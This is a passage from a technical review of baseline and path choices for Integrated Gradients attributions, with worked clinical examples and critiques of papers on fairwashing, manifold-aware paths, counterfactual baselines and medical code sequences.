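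Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) showed early on, in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, that someone could exploit this. In their simplest example, a bank's model gives the applicant's gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a column for taxes, which are always 40% of income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the model's score. This term is always zero, so the bank's decisions stay the same. But the weights on income and taxes become 400.1 and −1,000, so a gradient-based explanation makes gender look almost irrelevant.

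Their general theorem applies to any classifier whose data lie on a $d$-dimensional manifold in a $D$-dimensional space. For each such classifier, there is another that agrees with it everywhere on the manifold but whose explanations match almost any chosen target. After rescaling, the mean squared difference from the target is at most $d/D$, which is about 0.01 for a 10-dimensional manifold among 1,024 pixels. The theorem covers the plain gradient and two other methods, but the evidence for IG is experimental. Anders and colleagues retrained image classifiers until their explanations, including IG maps, resembled the number 42, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

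The proposed remedy is to discard the part of the explanation that points off the manifold. In the blood pressure example, projecting either model's gradient onto the plane gives slopes of −0.033 for systolic, −0.017 for diastolic and −0.017 for pulse pressure. Multiplying these by the patient's differences from the baseline gives attributions of +1.0, +0.33 and +0.17. The two models now have the same explanation, but it gives nonzero attributions to two columns that the original model ignores. The projection also requires estimating the tangent space, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one set of small colour photographs.

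Gradients can point off the manifold even when the developer is honest. Bordt and colleagues constructed a classification problem that a network trained in the ordinary way can solve without errors, while its gradients lie in the tangent space for about half the data and perpendicular to it for the rest. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, they measured the ratio of the length of the gradient's tangential part to its full length during training. The ratio started at about 0.1, the level expected for a random direction, rose quickly, then fell to 0.31 as the network fitted the labels more closely. Training the network to resist small malicious changes to its inputs raised the ratio to 0.68.

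### Measuring the distance along the path

A team can check a path before trying to correct it:

1. Put the features on a common scale, such as standard deviations in the training data.
2. For several hundred held-out patients, measure the distance from each one to the nearest training patient, and note the range that covers most of them.
3. Measure the same distance for the baseline and for records at $\alpha$ = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Leave the baseline patient and the explained patient out of the training set if they are in it, since otherwise the distances near the ends will be artificially small.
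4. Flag the stretches outside the held-out range, and calculate how much the model's output changes over them.

In the admission-time example, suppose 95% of held-out records lie within 0.05 of a training record. The line from midnight to 6 a.m. is 0.21 from the circle at $\alpha$ = 0.25 and 0.29 at the midpoint, and it is more than 0.05 away for about 90% of its length. A line from midnight to 2 a.m. is never more than 0.034 from the circle, so it stays within the 0.05 threshold. On a curved manifold, a baseline close to the patient keeps the path more realistic. This is one advantage of decision-boundary baselines and of generated healthy versions of the same patient.

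Flagged stretches of the path matter most when the model's output changes a lot over them. If 80% of the difference in output between baseline and patient builds up where the invented records resemble no real patient, most of the explanation comes from model behaviour that nobody has tested. Stretches with a small net change can matter too, because large contributions from individual features can cancel out, as they do in the altered blood pressure model.

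Distances can also mislead when there are many features, because averaging removes variation between patients. With 30 independent, standardised features, two patients are typically about 7.7 apart, but the midpoint between them is only about 6.7 from a third patient, and the average patient is about 5.5 from any patient. Invented records can therefore seem more typical than real ones. A team should flag records that are unusually close to or unusually far from the training data, and should directly check whether records obey any rules it knows, such as the one for pulse pressure.

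Another option is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. After training on real records, it should rebuild realistic inputs accurately and others poorly, so the difference between an input and its reconstruction measures how unusual the input is. The developer can compare this difference for points along the path with the difference for held-out patients. But some autoencoders also rebuild simple unrealistic inputs well, so the check is worth testing on records known to be impossible.

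### Choosing the baseline to align the explanation

Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, choose the baseline so that the resulting attributions lie as nearly as possible in the tangent space. They treat the list of attributions as a vector $v$ and split it into a part within the tangent space at the input, $\pi_x v$, and a part perpendicular to it. Their measure of alignment is

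$$\mu_x(v) = \frac{\|\pi_x v\|^2}{\|v\|^2}$$

It is 1 if the attributions lie entirely in the tangent space and 0 if they are perpendicular to it. To find the baseline, the method minimises half the squared length of the perpendicular part:

$$E_x(x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| IG(x, x') - \pi_x\, IG(x, x') \big\|^2$$

An autoencoder supplies the tangent space. Its decoder, the half that rebuilds an image from a few numbers, has partial derivatives with respect to those numbers that together give the directions in which a realistic image can change. Gradient descent then adjusts a separate baseline for each input to reduce $E_x$.

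Simpson and colleagues tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) and FER2013 (faces). They set the dimension of the tangent space at 10 for the digits and clothing and 144 for the photographs and faces. The optimised baselines gave much better alignment than four standard ones on all four datasets. They also illustrated the method with one image from each of three datasets:

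| Baseline | Digit | Face | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for alignment | 0.945 | 0.954 | 0.918 |
| Zero | 0.243 | 0.057 | 0.162 |
| Most distant image | 0.107 | 0.104 | 0.114 |
| Gaussian noise added to the image | 0.128 | 0.049 | 0.130 |
| Uniform noise | 0.181 | 0.076 | 0.121 |

Simpson and colleagues use a ratio of squared lengths, so the expected value for a random direction is $n/d$, where $n$ is the dimension of the tangent space and $d$ is the number of input values. The squared components of a unit vector along $d$ perpendicular directions add up to 1, so by symmetry each has an expected value of $1/d$, and $n$ of them together have an expected value of $n/d$. The paper instead gives the chance level as $\sqrt{n/d}$, which applies to the ratio of unsquared lengths that Bordt and colleagues used. This level is too high for squared lengths, and it makes the standard baselines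 look little better than chance.

For digits with 1,024 pixels, the correct chance level is about 0.01 instead of 0.10, so the standard baselines for the digits are 11 to 25 times as well aligned as a random direction. For the colour photographs, chance is 0.047 instead of 0.22. The paper describes the standard baselines for the photographs as significantly below chance, but it compares them with 0.22. The optimised baselines are still much better aligned than the standard ones, but the standard ones are not as poor as the paper suggests.

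Minimising $E_x$ also favours baselines close to the input. Simpson and colleagues exclude a baseline identical to the input, which gives zero attributions and $E_x = 0$. But a baseline very close to the input still makes all the attributions small and $E_x$ nearly zero, whether or not the attributions are well aligned. Suppose real patients lie on the line where pressure equals 100 minus 10 times lactate, which contains both the healthy person at (1, 90) and the patient at (4, 60) from the invented risk score. Moving the baseline 90% of the way from the healthy person to the patient divides $E_x$ by about 82 but leaves $\mu_x$ at 0.47. Maximising $\mu_x$ directly would avoid favouring a baseline just because it makes the attributions smaller.

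Both of those baselines are realistic, and so is the straight path, but the alignment is only 0.47. Real patients on this line have higher lactate when their pressure is lower. High lactate and low pressure both raise the risk score, so both attributions are positive. A vector with two positive entries can't point along a line on which one measurement rises as the other falls, so the low alignment doesn't make the explanation worse.

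The alignment of clinical attributions also depends on the units. Changing pressure from mmHg to kilopascals leaves the attributions at 1.875 and 2.175, but it changes the direction of the line, and $\mu_x$ falls from 0.47 to 0.05. This problem is less severe for images because pixels share a unit. The measure would be meaningless for a table of laboratory values unless someone first justified a common scale.

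### Picking the question to suit the answer

If an optimiser selects the baseline to make the explanation look good, the user doesn't know in advance what the patient will be compared with. Two patients with the same prediction may also get different attribution totals, as with the masking-test weights in the last section.

The optimiser can also hide a model's faults. Suppose a network relies on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of every image, and the attribution for the mark lies mostly outside the tangent space. The optimiser can improve the alignment by copying the mark into the baseline, which gives the mark zero attribution. The explanation then omits the mark even though the network still relies on it, which would be a serious failure in an audit.

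The argument for alignment is mainly that people find aligned explanations easier to read. Bordt and colleagues showed participants pairs of attribution maps for the same digit and asked which was more structured. In 600 comparisons, participants chose the better-aligned map 315 times and the other 143 times. Bordt and colleagues didn't ask them whether a map described the network correctly. They warn that a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, despite having nothing to do with the model. They consider alignment necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, though the lactate and pressure example suggests that it isn't necessary for tabular data.

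Simpson and colleagues evaluated only alignment, the property that their method optimises, so their results cannot show whether the explanations became more accurate. It would be safer to first choose baselines that all suit the same clinical question, such as healthy people of the patient's age, and then compare their alignment.

### Following a curved path

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, keep the baseline and change the path. They train a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that can also generate new data, and look for the shortest route from the baseline to the input through the images that its decoder can produce. If $\gamma(t)$ is a route through the autoencoder's compressed codes and $J$ is the matrix of the decoder's partial derivatives, the method minimises

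$$\frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \gamma'(t)^\top J(\gamma(t))^\top J(\gamma(t))\,\gamma'(t)\,dt$$

It then accumulates the classifier's gradients along the decoded route, multiplying each partial derivative by that pixel's own movement at each step.

For admission times, the compressed code could be a single angle, and the shortest route would follow the circle at constant speed. Suppose the score is the product of the two columns. From midnight to 6 a.m., ordinary IG gives attributions of −0.5 and +0.5, while the circular route gives −0.785 and +0.785. The score is zero at both times, so each pair sums to zero, as completeness requires.

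The researchers tested the method on photographs of pets and flowers using two measures, and lower scores are better on both. The first is the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly. The second, infidelity, is the squared difference between the change in output that the attributions imply when the input is altered and the actual change.

| Method | Largest change, pets | Infidelity, pets | Largest change, flowers | Infidelity, flowers |
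|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IG | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
| Manifold IG | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

Manifold IG's explanations also changed less than ordinary IG's when the researchers altered images to distort the explanations. But they designed the alterations against ordinary IG, and they acknowledge that new attacks could target their own method.

These large improvements were measured in a favourable set-up. Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions, not the original photographs, so the classifiers and the paths used the same kind of image. A hospital would usually be explaining a model trained on its actual records, but the path would end at a reconstruction of the patient's record. If the autoencoder turns a lactate of 4 into 3.6, the invented risk score at the end of the path is 2.92 instead of 3.2, and the attributions explain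 the reconstruction's score instead of the patient's.

The baselines were still plain black and white images. The autoencoders could not reproduce them, which is good evidence that they lie off the manifold of pet photographs, so the researchers added black and white images to the autoencoders' training data. This allows a path to reach the baseline, but the baseline still looks nothing like a pet. For clinical data, it would make more sense to start with a real patient's data as the baseline, then decide whether a curved path is worth the extra computation and the dependence on a second model.

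### Following the model's predictions

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) specifies a neutral prediction, with equal probability for every class, instead of a baseline input. It follows the shortest route from the model's current prediction to the neutral one under the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard measure of how far apart probability distributions are. To compute this route, it takes the square root of each probability, moves at constant speed along an arc of a sphere, and squares the results. For the patient with a score of 3.2, whose predicted probability is 0.96, the halfway point on the route to 0.5 is about 0.78.

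The method then searches for inputs with those predictions, starting from the patient's own data. Each step moves the input towards the next prediction, while limiting both how much the prediction changes and how far the input moves. The input where the search stops is the baseline. Its prediction may not be exactly neutral. The attributions sum to the difference in logit between the patient's data and this baseline, apart from numerical error.

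This procedure does not require the intermediate inputs to resemble real data. Networks often respond strongly to tiny patterns of pixels that people can't see, so Martino and Tschiatschek penalise images that are not smooth. Without the penalty, the intermediate images became speckled and the explanations scored worse. A clinical table of laboratory values has no neighbouring pixels to smooth, so it would need a different restriction. Martino and Tschiatschek say that uses beyond images need suitable restrictions and separate validation.

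On six image networks, FRInGe had its clearest advantage on a test of whether the sizes of the attributions match the rise in the model's confidence as pixels are restored. Its average score was higher than those of ten existing methods on five of them. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for IG and 0.577 for a method that gradually sharpens a blurred image. The blurring method did better than FRInGe on simpler tests of the pixel ranking, perhaps because those tests also used blurring. FRInGe was less sensitive than IG to small changes in the input on only two of the six networks.

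The method still compares the input with the stopping point, even though the user never chose that point. A clinician would need to see a record of it to know why one feature received more credit than another.

### Changing the weights instead of the path

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight line and the black baseline but divide the credit differently. At each step along the line, they take the change in the model's output and share it among the features with weights

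$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is the partial derivative for feature $i$. A large $\tau$ makes the weights nearly equal, and a small one concentrates the credit on the features with the steepest slopes. The weights sum to 1, so the attributions still sum to the difference in output.

The researchers prove an upper limit on how much a small change in the input can alter the explanation. One part of the limit reflects the change in the model's output and doesn't depend on $\tau$, while the other reflects changes in the weights and is proportional to $1/\tau$. In their experiments, the explanations were about 47 times as stable on average as those of the next-best method, but only 0.44% better on tests of the pixel ranking.

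A very large $\tau$ makes the attributions stable but uninformative, because every feature gets the same credit. A feature that the model ignores also gets a share, because $\exp(0) = 1$. If we add such a feature to the invented risk score and use the healthy person at (1, 90) as the baseline with $\tau = 3$, lactate receives about 1.5, pressure 1.3 and the ignored feature 1.3. Myana and colleagues found this value of $\tau$ effective across several image models. In an image with thousands of pixels, an equal share is tiny and mostly unnoticeable, but in a table with few features it could make an ignored feature look like a risk factor. The method also evaluates the model at the same unrealistic points as IG, so it reduces the effect of erratic gradients without making the path more realistic.

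### True to the model or true to the data

Some researchers think an explanation should describe the model's behaviour even where there are no data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), a paper on Shapley values, compares two ways of replacing a feature whose value is treated as unknown. The first ignores the patient's other values, so it can create impossible records. The second uses only values that fit the rest of the record, but it can credit features the model ignores, as described in the last section. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the same dispute between earlier researchers. Janzing and colleagues objected that the second approach confuses association with causation, while Aas and colleagues objected that the first can give implausibly large attributions to strongly correlated features.

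Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. In their linear model that predicted death within five years, the explanation that respected correlations gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use. Such credit could help an auditor check whether a model indirectly uses a sensitive characteristic.

In their loan example, they reset each applicant's most important features to the average and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much more when the features were chosen using explanations that described the model directly. That result is partly built into the test, which changes features one at a time without changing those that normally move with them. Their other example used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Explanations that followed the correlations between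 genes recovered more of the 40. But the direct explanation also improved when the researchers switched to a kind of model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. A scientist who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation.

The case for being true to the model is strongest when someone wants to know how the model might fail. If a typing error means pulse pressure no longer matches the other two values, the original and altered blood pressure models will give different predictions. An explanation that hides the altered model's large weights would also hide that danger. But when a patient's values are recorded correctly, the two models give the same prediction, and an attribution of −2.0 for diastolic pressure distracts a doctor reading the explanation.

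Adding up the attributions for features that are tied together serves both readers in this example. On a realistic path, the attributions for the three blood pressure columns add up to +1.5 in the original model, in the altered model and after projection onto the plane. The sum describes how the model responds to the patient's blood pressure without relying on a split between the columns that the data can't determine. An engineer can still examine the columns separately. Grouping is not an exact solution for features that are more loosely correlated, but it still makes their combined contribution less sensitive to how the model's weights happen to be divided among them.

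## Using a healthy version of the same patient as the baseline

A baseline close to the patient helps keep the path near real data. The closest baseline that still makes a useful comparison is often the same patient without the disease. No such record exists, so a developer has to construct one. Researchers call it a counterfactual baseline because it describes how the patient's data would look if the patient were healthy.

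*IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) calls for a counterfactual baseline that is realistic, has a different predicted class from the patient's own data, and resembles that data closely enough to compare the two directly. Data from a randomly chosen healthy patient is realistic and usually has a different predicted class, but it may differ greatly from the patient's own data.

### Moving towards the nearest patient with the opposite prediction

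Duell, Seisenberger and Fan (2023), in *Counterfactual-Integrated Gradients*, adapted this idea to tables of medical records. Duell (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Medical Science*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the method:

1. Among the patients with the opposite predicted class, find the one nearest to the patient.
2. Move along the straight line towards that neighbour until the predicted probability reaches 0.5.
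3. Use the stopping point as the baseline.

Take the patient with a lactate of 4 and a pressure of 60, treat the invented risk score as a logit, and suppose the nearest patient with the opposite prediction is (1, 90). The line crosses the decision boundary 77% of the way along, at about (1.69, 83.1). Lactate then gets 1.48 and pressure 1.72, which sum to the patient's score of 3.2. With (1, 90) itself as the baseline, they would get 1.875 and 2.175. The two features' shares hardly change, but the total now covers only the part of the difference that takes the prediction across the boundary. (Duell runs the path from the patient to the baseline, which reverses the signs.)

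The thesis tests the method on artificial records of patients with lymphoma or skin, breast or rectal cancer. The records come from the Simulacrum, a dataset modelled on England's cancer registry. The task was to predict whether a patient would survive for at least six months. Duell compared the method with two others that search for counterfactual records, DiCE and one by Wachter and colleagues. When he repeated the explanations of 100 patients ten times, his method gave identical attributions every time, while DiCE's importance scores varied by 0.18 to 0.25 on average.

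That result follows from the design, since a calculation with no random step always returns the same answer. His proof that the baseline is never further from the patient than the neighbour also follows from the design, because the baseline lies on the line between the two. Neither comparison includes another IG baseline, such as the average patient, so neither can show whether the nearest neighbour gives better attributions.

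The stopping point also differs from the patient in some respects. If the patient is 66 and the neighbour is 50, the baseline in the example above has an age of about 54, so age receives part of the attribution.

### Generating the healthy version

A generative model can instead edit the patient's own data. medXGAN (2022), an early example for medical images, gives each image one code for anatomy and another for disease. Setting the disease code to zero produces a healthy image with the same anatomy.

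medXGAN also introduced a variant of IG called Latent Integrated Gradients. It moves gradually between the codes for the healthy and diseased images and collects the classifier's gradients at the images generated along the way. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, give the attribution to pixel $i$ as

$$LIG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x^k)$$

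where $x^1, \dots, x^m$ are the generated images.

This formula loses completeness when the images follow a curved route, because it multiplies the average slope by the overall difference instead of by the movement at each step. In the admission-time example, suppose the output is the square of the first column, so the output falls from 1 at midnight to 0 at 6 a.m. Along the circle, the formula attributes −1.27 to the first column and 0 to the second, which doesn't add up to the output's change of −1. Manifold IG avoids this by using each pixel's movement at every step.

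### Absence of signal and absence of disease

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (August 2025, since revised), by Alexander Geiger and colleagues, is the most detailed medical test of counterfactual baselines. They distinguish two kinds of missingness. Basic missingness is the absence of signal, which an all-zero input represents. Semantic missingness is the absence of disease, which they want to represent with a clinically normal version of the same input.

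The main example is high-resolution manometry, which measures pressure along the oesophagus while a patient swallows. A healthy swallow produces a band of high pressure that travels towards the stomach. In some disorders the band is weak or absent, so the sign of disease is a lack of signal.

Suppose pressures run from 0 to 1, and a patient has 0.02 where a healthy swallow would reach 0.60. With a baseline of zero, the difference between the input and the baseline in IG's formula is 0.02. With the healthy version as the baseline, it is −0.58, which is 29 times as large in magnitude. If the model's average slope is the same in both cases, the missing band gets 29 times as much credit. A baseline of zero therefore gives very little credit to the most important finding.

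Geiger and colleagues also used chest X-rays and brain scans. The disease in the X-rays was pneumothorax, in which air around the lung can appear as a dark area. The brain tumours mostly appeared bright because of a contrast agent, so a dark baseline should hide much less of them.

### Two ways to generate the baseline

For each dataset, Geiger and colleagues trained a classifier and two kinds of generator. One generator is a variational autoencoder, whose decoder $D$ turns a code $z$ into an image. In principle, the healthy version of an image $x$ comes from the code that minimises

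$$\mathcal{L}\big(C(D(z)),\ \text{normal}\big) + \lambda\,\|x - D(z)\|^2$$

where $C$ is the classifier and $\mathcal{L}$ is small when it confidently classifies the decoded image as normal. The second term penalises changes to the patient's image.

In practice, the researchers set $\lambda$ to zero. They start from the patient's own code and adjust it until the classifier is 99% confident that the decoded image is normal, or until they reach 50 steps. How closely the baseline resembles the patient therefore depends on the search stopping early. The decoder also reproduces images imperfectly, so the baseline can differ from the original even in healthy areas.

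The other generator is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The researchers trained it with the images' disease labels. To make a healthy version, they added noise to the patient's image, then removed it while steering the result towards the label "normal". More noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the patient's anatomy. They used 70% of the full noise schedule for manometry and brain scans and 20% for chest X-rays.

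They then pull weakly changed areas back towards the original image and keep the strongly changed ones. This removes small accidental edits, but it also directly reduces the attributions outside the strongly changed areas. Some of the diffusion baseline's precision may therefore come from this step.

The autoencoders took between 28 and 65 minutes to train on one graphics processor, while the diffusion models took between 11 and 41 hours. After training, either could make a baseline in about 2.5 seconds or less on average.

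### How well the attributions matched the diseased region

The researchers compared each explanation with a mask, an outline of the diseased region drawn by annotators. One score is the share of attribution outside the mask,

$$\frac{\sum_i A_i(1 - M_i)}{\sum_i A_i}$$

where $A_i$ is the size of the attribution to pixel $i$, and $M_i$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. Lower is better. The manometry figures below come from the current version of the paper and the others from the version of August 2025.

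| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| One autoencoder counterfactual | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The counterfactual baseline helped most with manometry, as expected from the argument about missing signals. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 15%" is relative. The share of attribution outside the mask fell by 13 percentage points, from 0.85 to 0.72, so most of the attribution was still outside. How poor that result is depends on the size of the mask. If the mask covered a tenth of the recording, attributions spread evenly over the image would score 0.90.

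Baselines made by averaging normal cases reached only 0.81 to 0.82 on manometry. Using healthy people as the reference therefore gave a small improvement, and most of the gain came from tailoring the healthy version to the patient.

On chest X-rays, simple baselines did nearly as well as counterfactuals. In the 2025 version, a blurred copy of the image scored 0.87 (lower is better), compared with 0.90 for the single counterfactual and 0.86 for the average over 50 counterfactuals. Geiger and colleagues also measured how often a pixel inside the mask ranks above one outside it. An all-white baseline did best at 0.83, compared with 0.82 for both zeros and the 50 counterfactuals, and 0.79 for the single one. On the brain scans, zeros also scored close to the counterfactuals, at 0.93 compared with 0.93 and 0.94.

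The chest X-ray result probably reflects poor counterfactuals. The researchers measured how far the generated images were from real healthy images, using the classifier's internal features. Taking the distance between two sets of healthy images as the minimum, one can calculate how much of the gap between diseased and healthy images each generator closed. The autoencoder closed 60% for manometry and 78% for brain scans, but only 7% for chest X-rays. The diffusion model closed about 45%, 35% and 17%. (This comparison favours the autoencoder, whose search uses the same classifier.)

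The generators changed the diseased region more than the rest of the image. For manometry, the average change per pixel was about 3.2 times as large inside the mask as outside it. But if the mask covered a tenth of the recording, about 74% of the total change would still fall outside it.

All these scores come from diseased cases that the classifier got right: 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain scans. They don't measure how good the explanations are for false alarms or missed diagnoses, where a clinician may need them most.

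### Comparison with the raw difference and related methods

Subtracting the healthy version from the patient's image shows everything the generator changed, including accidental changes that the classifier ignores. IG multiplies each difference by the model's average slope, so changes that the classifier hardly responds to get small attributions. For the patient at (4, 60) and a healthy version at (1, 90), the raw differences of 3 mmol/L and −30 mmHg can't be compared because their units differ, but the attributions of 1.875 and 2.175 are both in units of the risk score.

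Geiger and colleagues found that the raw difference did significantly worse than IG with the same baselines on almost every measure and dataset. The exception was in manometry, on a measure of how precisely the highest values matched the mask. There, the generator's edits alone located the abnormality well, so the classifier's gradients may add less than one would think from the attribution map.

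Their baselines also outperformed the methods of Duell and colleagues and of Zhuo and Ge, as well as Latent Integrated Gradients. That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because they replaced medXGAN's generator with their own autoencoder, and their formula follows a straight line between two decoded images instead of moving through the codes. The comparison therefore tests the effect of replacing the patient's image with a reconstruction, and provides little evidence about medXGAN's curved route.

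### What the two propositions prove

Geiger and colleagues support the method with two mathematical results. They define a perfect counterfactual baseline as one that has a neutral prediction and differs from the patient's data only in the features that cause the prediction. Their first result is that, with such a baseline, IG gives all the attribution to those features. For every other feature, the difference $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, so the attribution is zero, and by completeness the remaining attributions sum to the whole difference in output.

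The result is correct, but it follows mostly from the definition, since IG gives zero attribution to any feature that matches the baseline. The autoencoder's stopping rule also aims for 99% confidence in "normal" rather than a neutral prediction that favours no class. In a two-class model, that confidence corresponds to a disease logit of −4.6, so the attributions explain how far the model's output is from a confident prediction of health.

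The second proposition concerns imperfect baselines. Let $x^*$ be the perfect counterfactual and $b$ any other baseline. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$ and no partial derivative exceeds $G$, then

$$\|IG(x; b) - IG(x; x^*)\| \le \left(\frac{L}{2}\|x - x^*\| + G\right)\|b - x^*\|$$

The $L$ term accounts for the path crossing a region with different slopes, and the $G$ term accounts for each feature moving a different distance. A baseline closer to the perfect counterfactual therefore has a smaller upper bound on its error, but its actual error can be larger.

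For example, suppose the perfect healthy version of the patient at (4, 60) is (1, 90). One generator returns (3, 90), which is 2 units from the perfect version, and another returns (1, 80), which is 10 units from it. The closer baseline gives attributions of 0.625 and 2.325, with an error of 1.26. The more distant one gives 1.95 and 1.45, with an error of 0.73, so the closer baseline gives the worse explanation. Rescaling the features could change which baseline counts as closer. Pixels in an image share a unit, but a baseline can still be far from the perfect one without causing any error in the attributions if the two differ only in pixels that the classifier ignores.

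The experiments suggest that closeness often helps anyway. Geiger and colleagues implanted artificial tumours in half of their healthy brain images and trained a new classifier to detect them, so the original images served as exact counterfactuals. As the researchers moved the baseline from the original image through the generated versions to zeros, the explanations gradually got worse. Adding noise to the generated baselines also made the explanations worse on all three real datasets. In these tests, the researchers changed a good baseline only in particular ways, so the results don't establish that the closer of any two baselines is better.

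### Circularity

A feature can get credit only if the generator changes it, so the choice of generator partly determines the explanation. The problem is worse with the autoencoder, because its search uses the classifier it is supposed to help explain. Geiger and colleagues reply that the diffusion model generates its healthy version without using the classifier. This removes the feedback from the classifier to the baseline, but unchanged features still get zero credit.

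Suppose a chest X-ray classifier has learned to recognise pneumothorax mainly from the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Its logit is −5, plus 1 if the lung has collapsed and 7 if there is a drain. A patient with both has a logit of 3. If the diffusion model restores the lung but leaves the drain, the logit falls only to 2, and Integrated Gradients attributes the whole difference to the lung and none to the drain. The explanation would look medically sensible even though the classifier relies mostly on the drain.

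The classifier still gives this supposedly healthy image an 88% probability of pneumothorax, so a developer who checks the prediction at the baseline can see that something else is driving it. The autoencoder's search wouldn't stop at this image, because its target is 99% confidence in "normal". If the decoder can remove the drain, the search will probably remove it, and IG will then give the drain a credit of 7. Using the classifier in the search can therefore help an auditor find such shortcuts.

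### Why a good overlap score may mislead

The drain example also shows a weakness of scoring explanations against a mask. The drain lies at least partly outside the diseased region, so an explanation that gives it credit would score worse than a misleading one that gives credit only to the lung.

If a generator repainted only the masked region, every pixel outside the mask would get zero attribution, even if the classifier had random weights. The explanation would then score perfectly on overlap with the mask. Overlap therefore measures whether an explanation looks medically plausible, and the generator alone can produce much of that plausibility.

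Ablation tests check whether the classifier relies on the highest-ranked pixels by removing them and measuring how fast its confidence falls. The 2025 version of the paper reported that counterfactual baselines were consistently among the best on these tests, but in the current version, Geiger and colleagues no longer treat the tests as a meaningful measure for their purpose.

The researchers changed their minds after testing a reference map, which they made by taking the attributions from the zero baseline and erasing everything outside the mask. This left no attributions in the wrong place, so the map should have done well if the test rewarded medically correct locations, but it was not consistently among the best. The results also varied with the value that replaced the removed pixels, and the researchers found no clear way to choose it.

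This is good evidence that ablation tests and masks measure different things. The ablation tests may still be right about the classifier, which may well use pixels outside the mask. The reference map is also flawed in manometry because, inside the mask, it keeps the zero baseline's ranking, which gives almost no credit to missing pressure. It can therefore highlight the right region but rank the wrong pixels first.

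### Healthy versions of tabular records

Geiger and colleagues tested their method only on images, including manometry recordings treated as images. For a table of patient records, we first have to decide which columns the generator may change. Age should normally stay fixed, since recovering from sepsis doesn't make a patient younger. Lenatti's doctoral thesis on preventing diabetes and cardiovascular disease limits which features counterfactuals may change and makes the changes follow a causal structure. Fixed features get zero attribution, so an auditor can't use this kind of baseline to measure how much a model relies on age or sex.

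An example from intensive care shows how much attributions can vary with the choice of counterfactual. *Enhancing the Value of Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Jia, McDermid and Habli, 2021) explained a network that predicts whether a patient still needs mechanical ventilation. For one 78-year-old woman, the predicted probability was 0.93. The paper used DiCE to generate four versions of her record that the network classified as ready to come off the ventilator, then attributed each change in output with DeepLIFT, which, like IG, compares an input with a reference. The table shows the three features with the largest contributions.

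| Version | Predicted probability | Ventilator mode | Sedation score | Pressure setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.23 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.44 | −0.32 | about 0 |
| 3 | 0.14 | −0.52 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0 | −0.37 | −0.12 |

Age, sex and ethnicity were the same in all four versions, so their scores were zero. Ventilator mode ranked first in three versions, but it didn't change in the fourth, where the sedation score ranked first. The scores are negative because Jia and colleagues used the patient's actual record as the reference and explained the change towards coming off the ventilator. Using the counterfactual as the IG baseline would instead explain why she still needs ventilation.

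Some of the changes are hard to believe together. In the first version, the pressure that the ventilator maintains at the end of each breath falls from 10 to 1.1, while the average airway pressure stays at 14. In a real patient, lowering one would normally lower the other. A generator for tabular records should change such measurements together and recalculate any column derived from others. For instance, if it lowers a patient's creatinine, it must also raise the kidney filtration rate that the laboratory calculates from creatinine.

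Even a generator that produces plausible values can only estimate what is normal for a particular patient. The patient in the invented example has a pressure of 60, but her record may not show her pressure before she fell ill. If her usual pressure is 70 and her usual lactate is 1, Integrated Gradients attributes 2.025 to lactate and 0.725 to pressure. If her usual pressure is instead 105 because she has long-standing high blood pressure, the attributions are 1.76 for lactate and 3.26 for pressure. A measurement from before the illness would be better evidence of what is normal for her than a generated value.

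Without one, a developer can generate several healthy versions and look at how the explanation varies. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) derives importance scores from a set of counterfactuals and tests whether changing a feature is necessary or sufficient to change the predicted class. Changing the features ranked highest by two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, was often neither necessary nor sufficient. In the ventilation example, the fourth version shows that changing the ventilator mode isn't necessary, even though the mode has the largest attribution in the other three.

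## Baselines for sequences of medical codes

Hospitals record much of a patient's history as codes, one for each diagnosis, prescription, procedure or laboratory test. Many clinical models process these codes in date order, as a language model processes words. Most of these models are transformers, networks in which the meaning of each item depends on the items around it. Codes are names, so unlike lactate measurements, they have no average or healthy value. The developer still has to choose what the baseline contains at each position in the sequence.

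### From codes to vectors

A model stores each code under a number, which it uses only to look up the code's embedding. The documentation of PyHealth, an open-source library for clinical models, shows why IG can't use the numbers themselves. If type 2 diabetes is number 245 and the baseline is 0, the points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from the baseline to the code's number are 61.25, 122.5 and 183.75. The model has no embeddings for these numbers. Rounding them wouldn't help, because 61 might be the number for an unrelated condition, such as a broken wrist.

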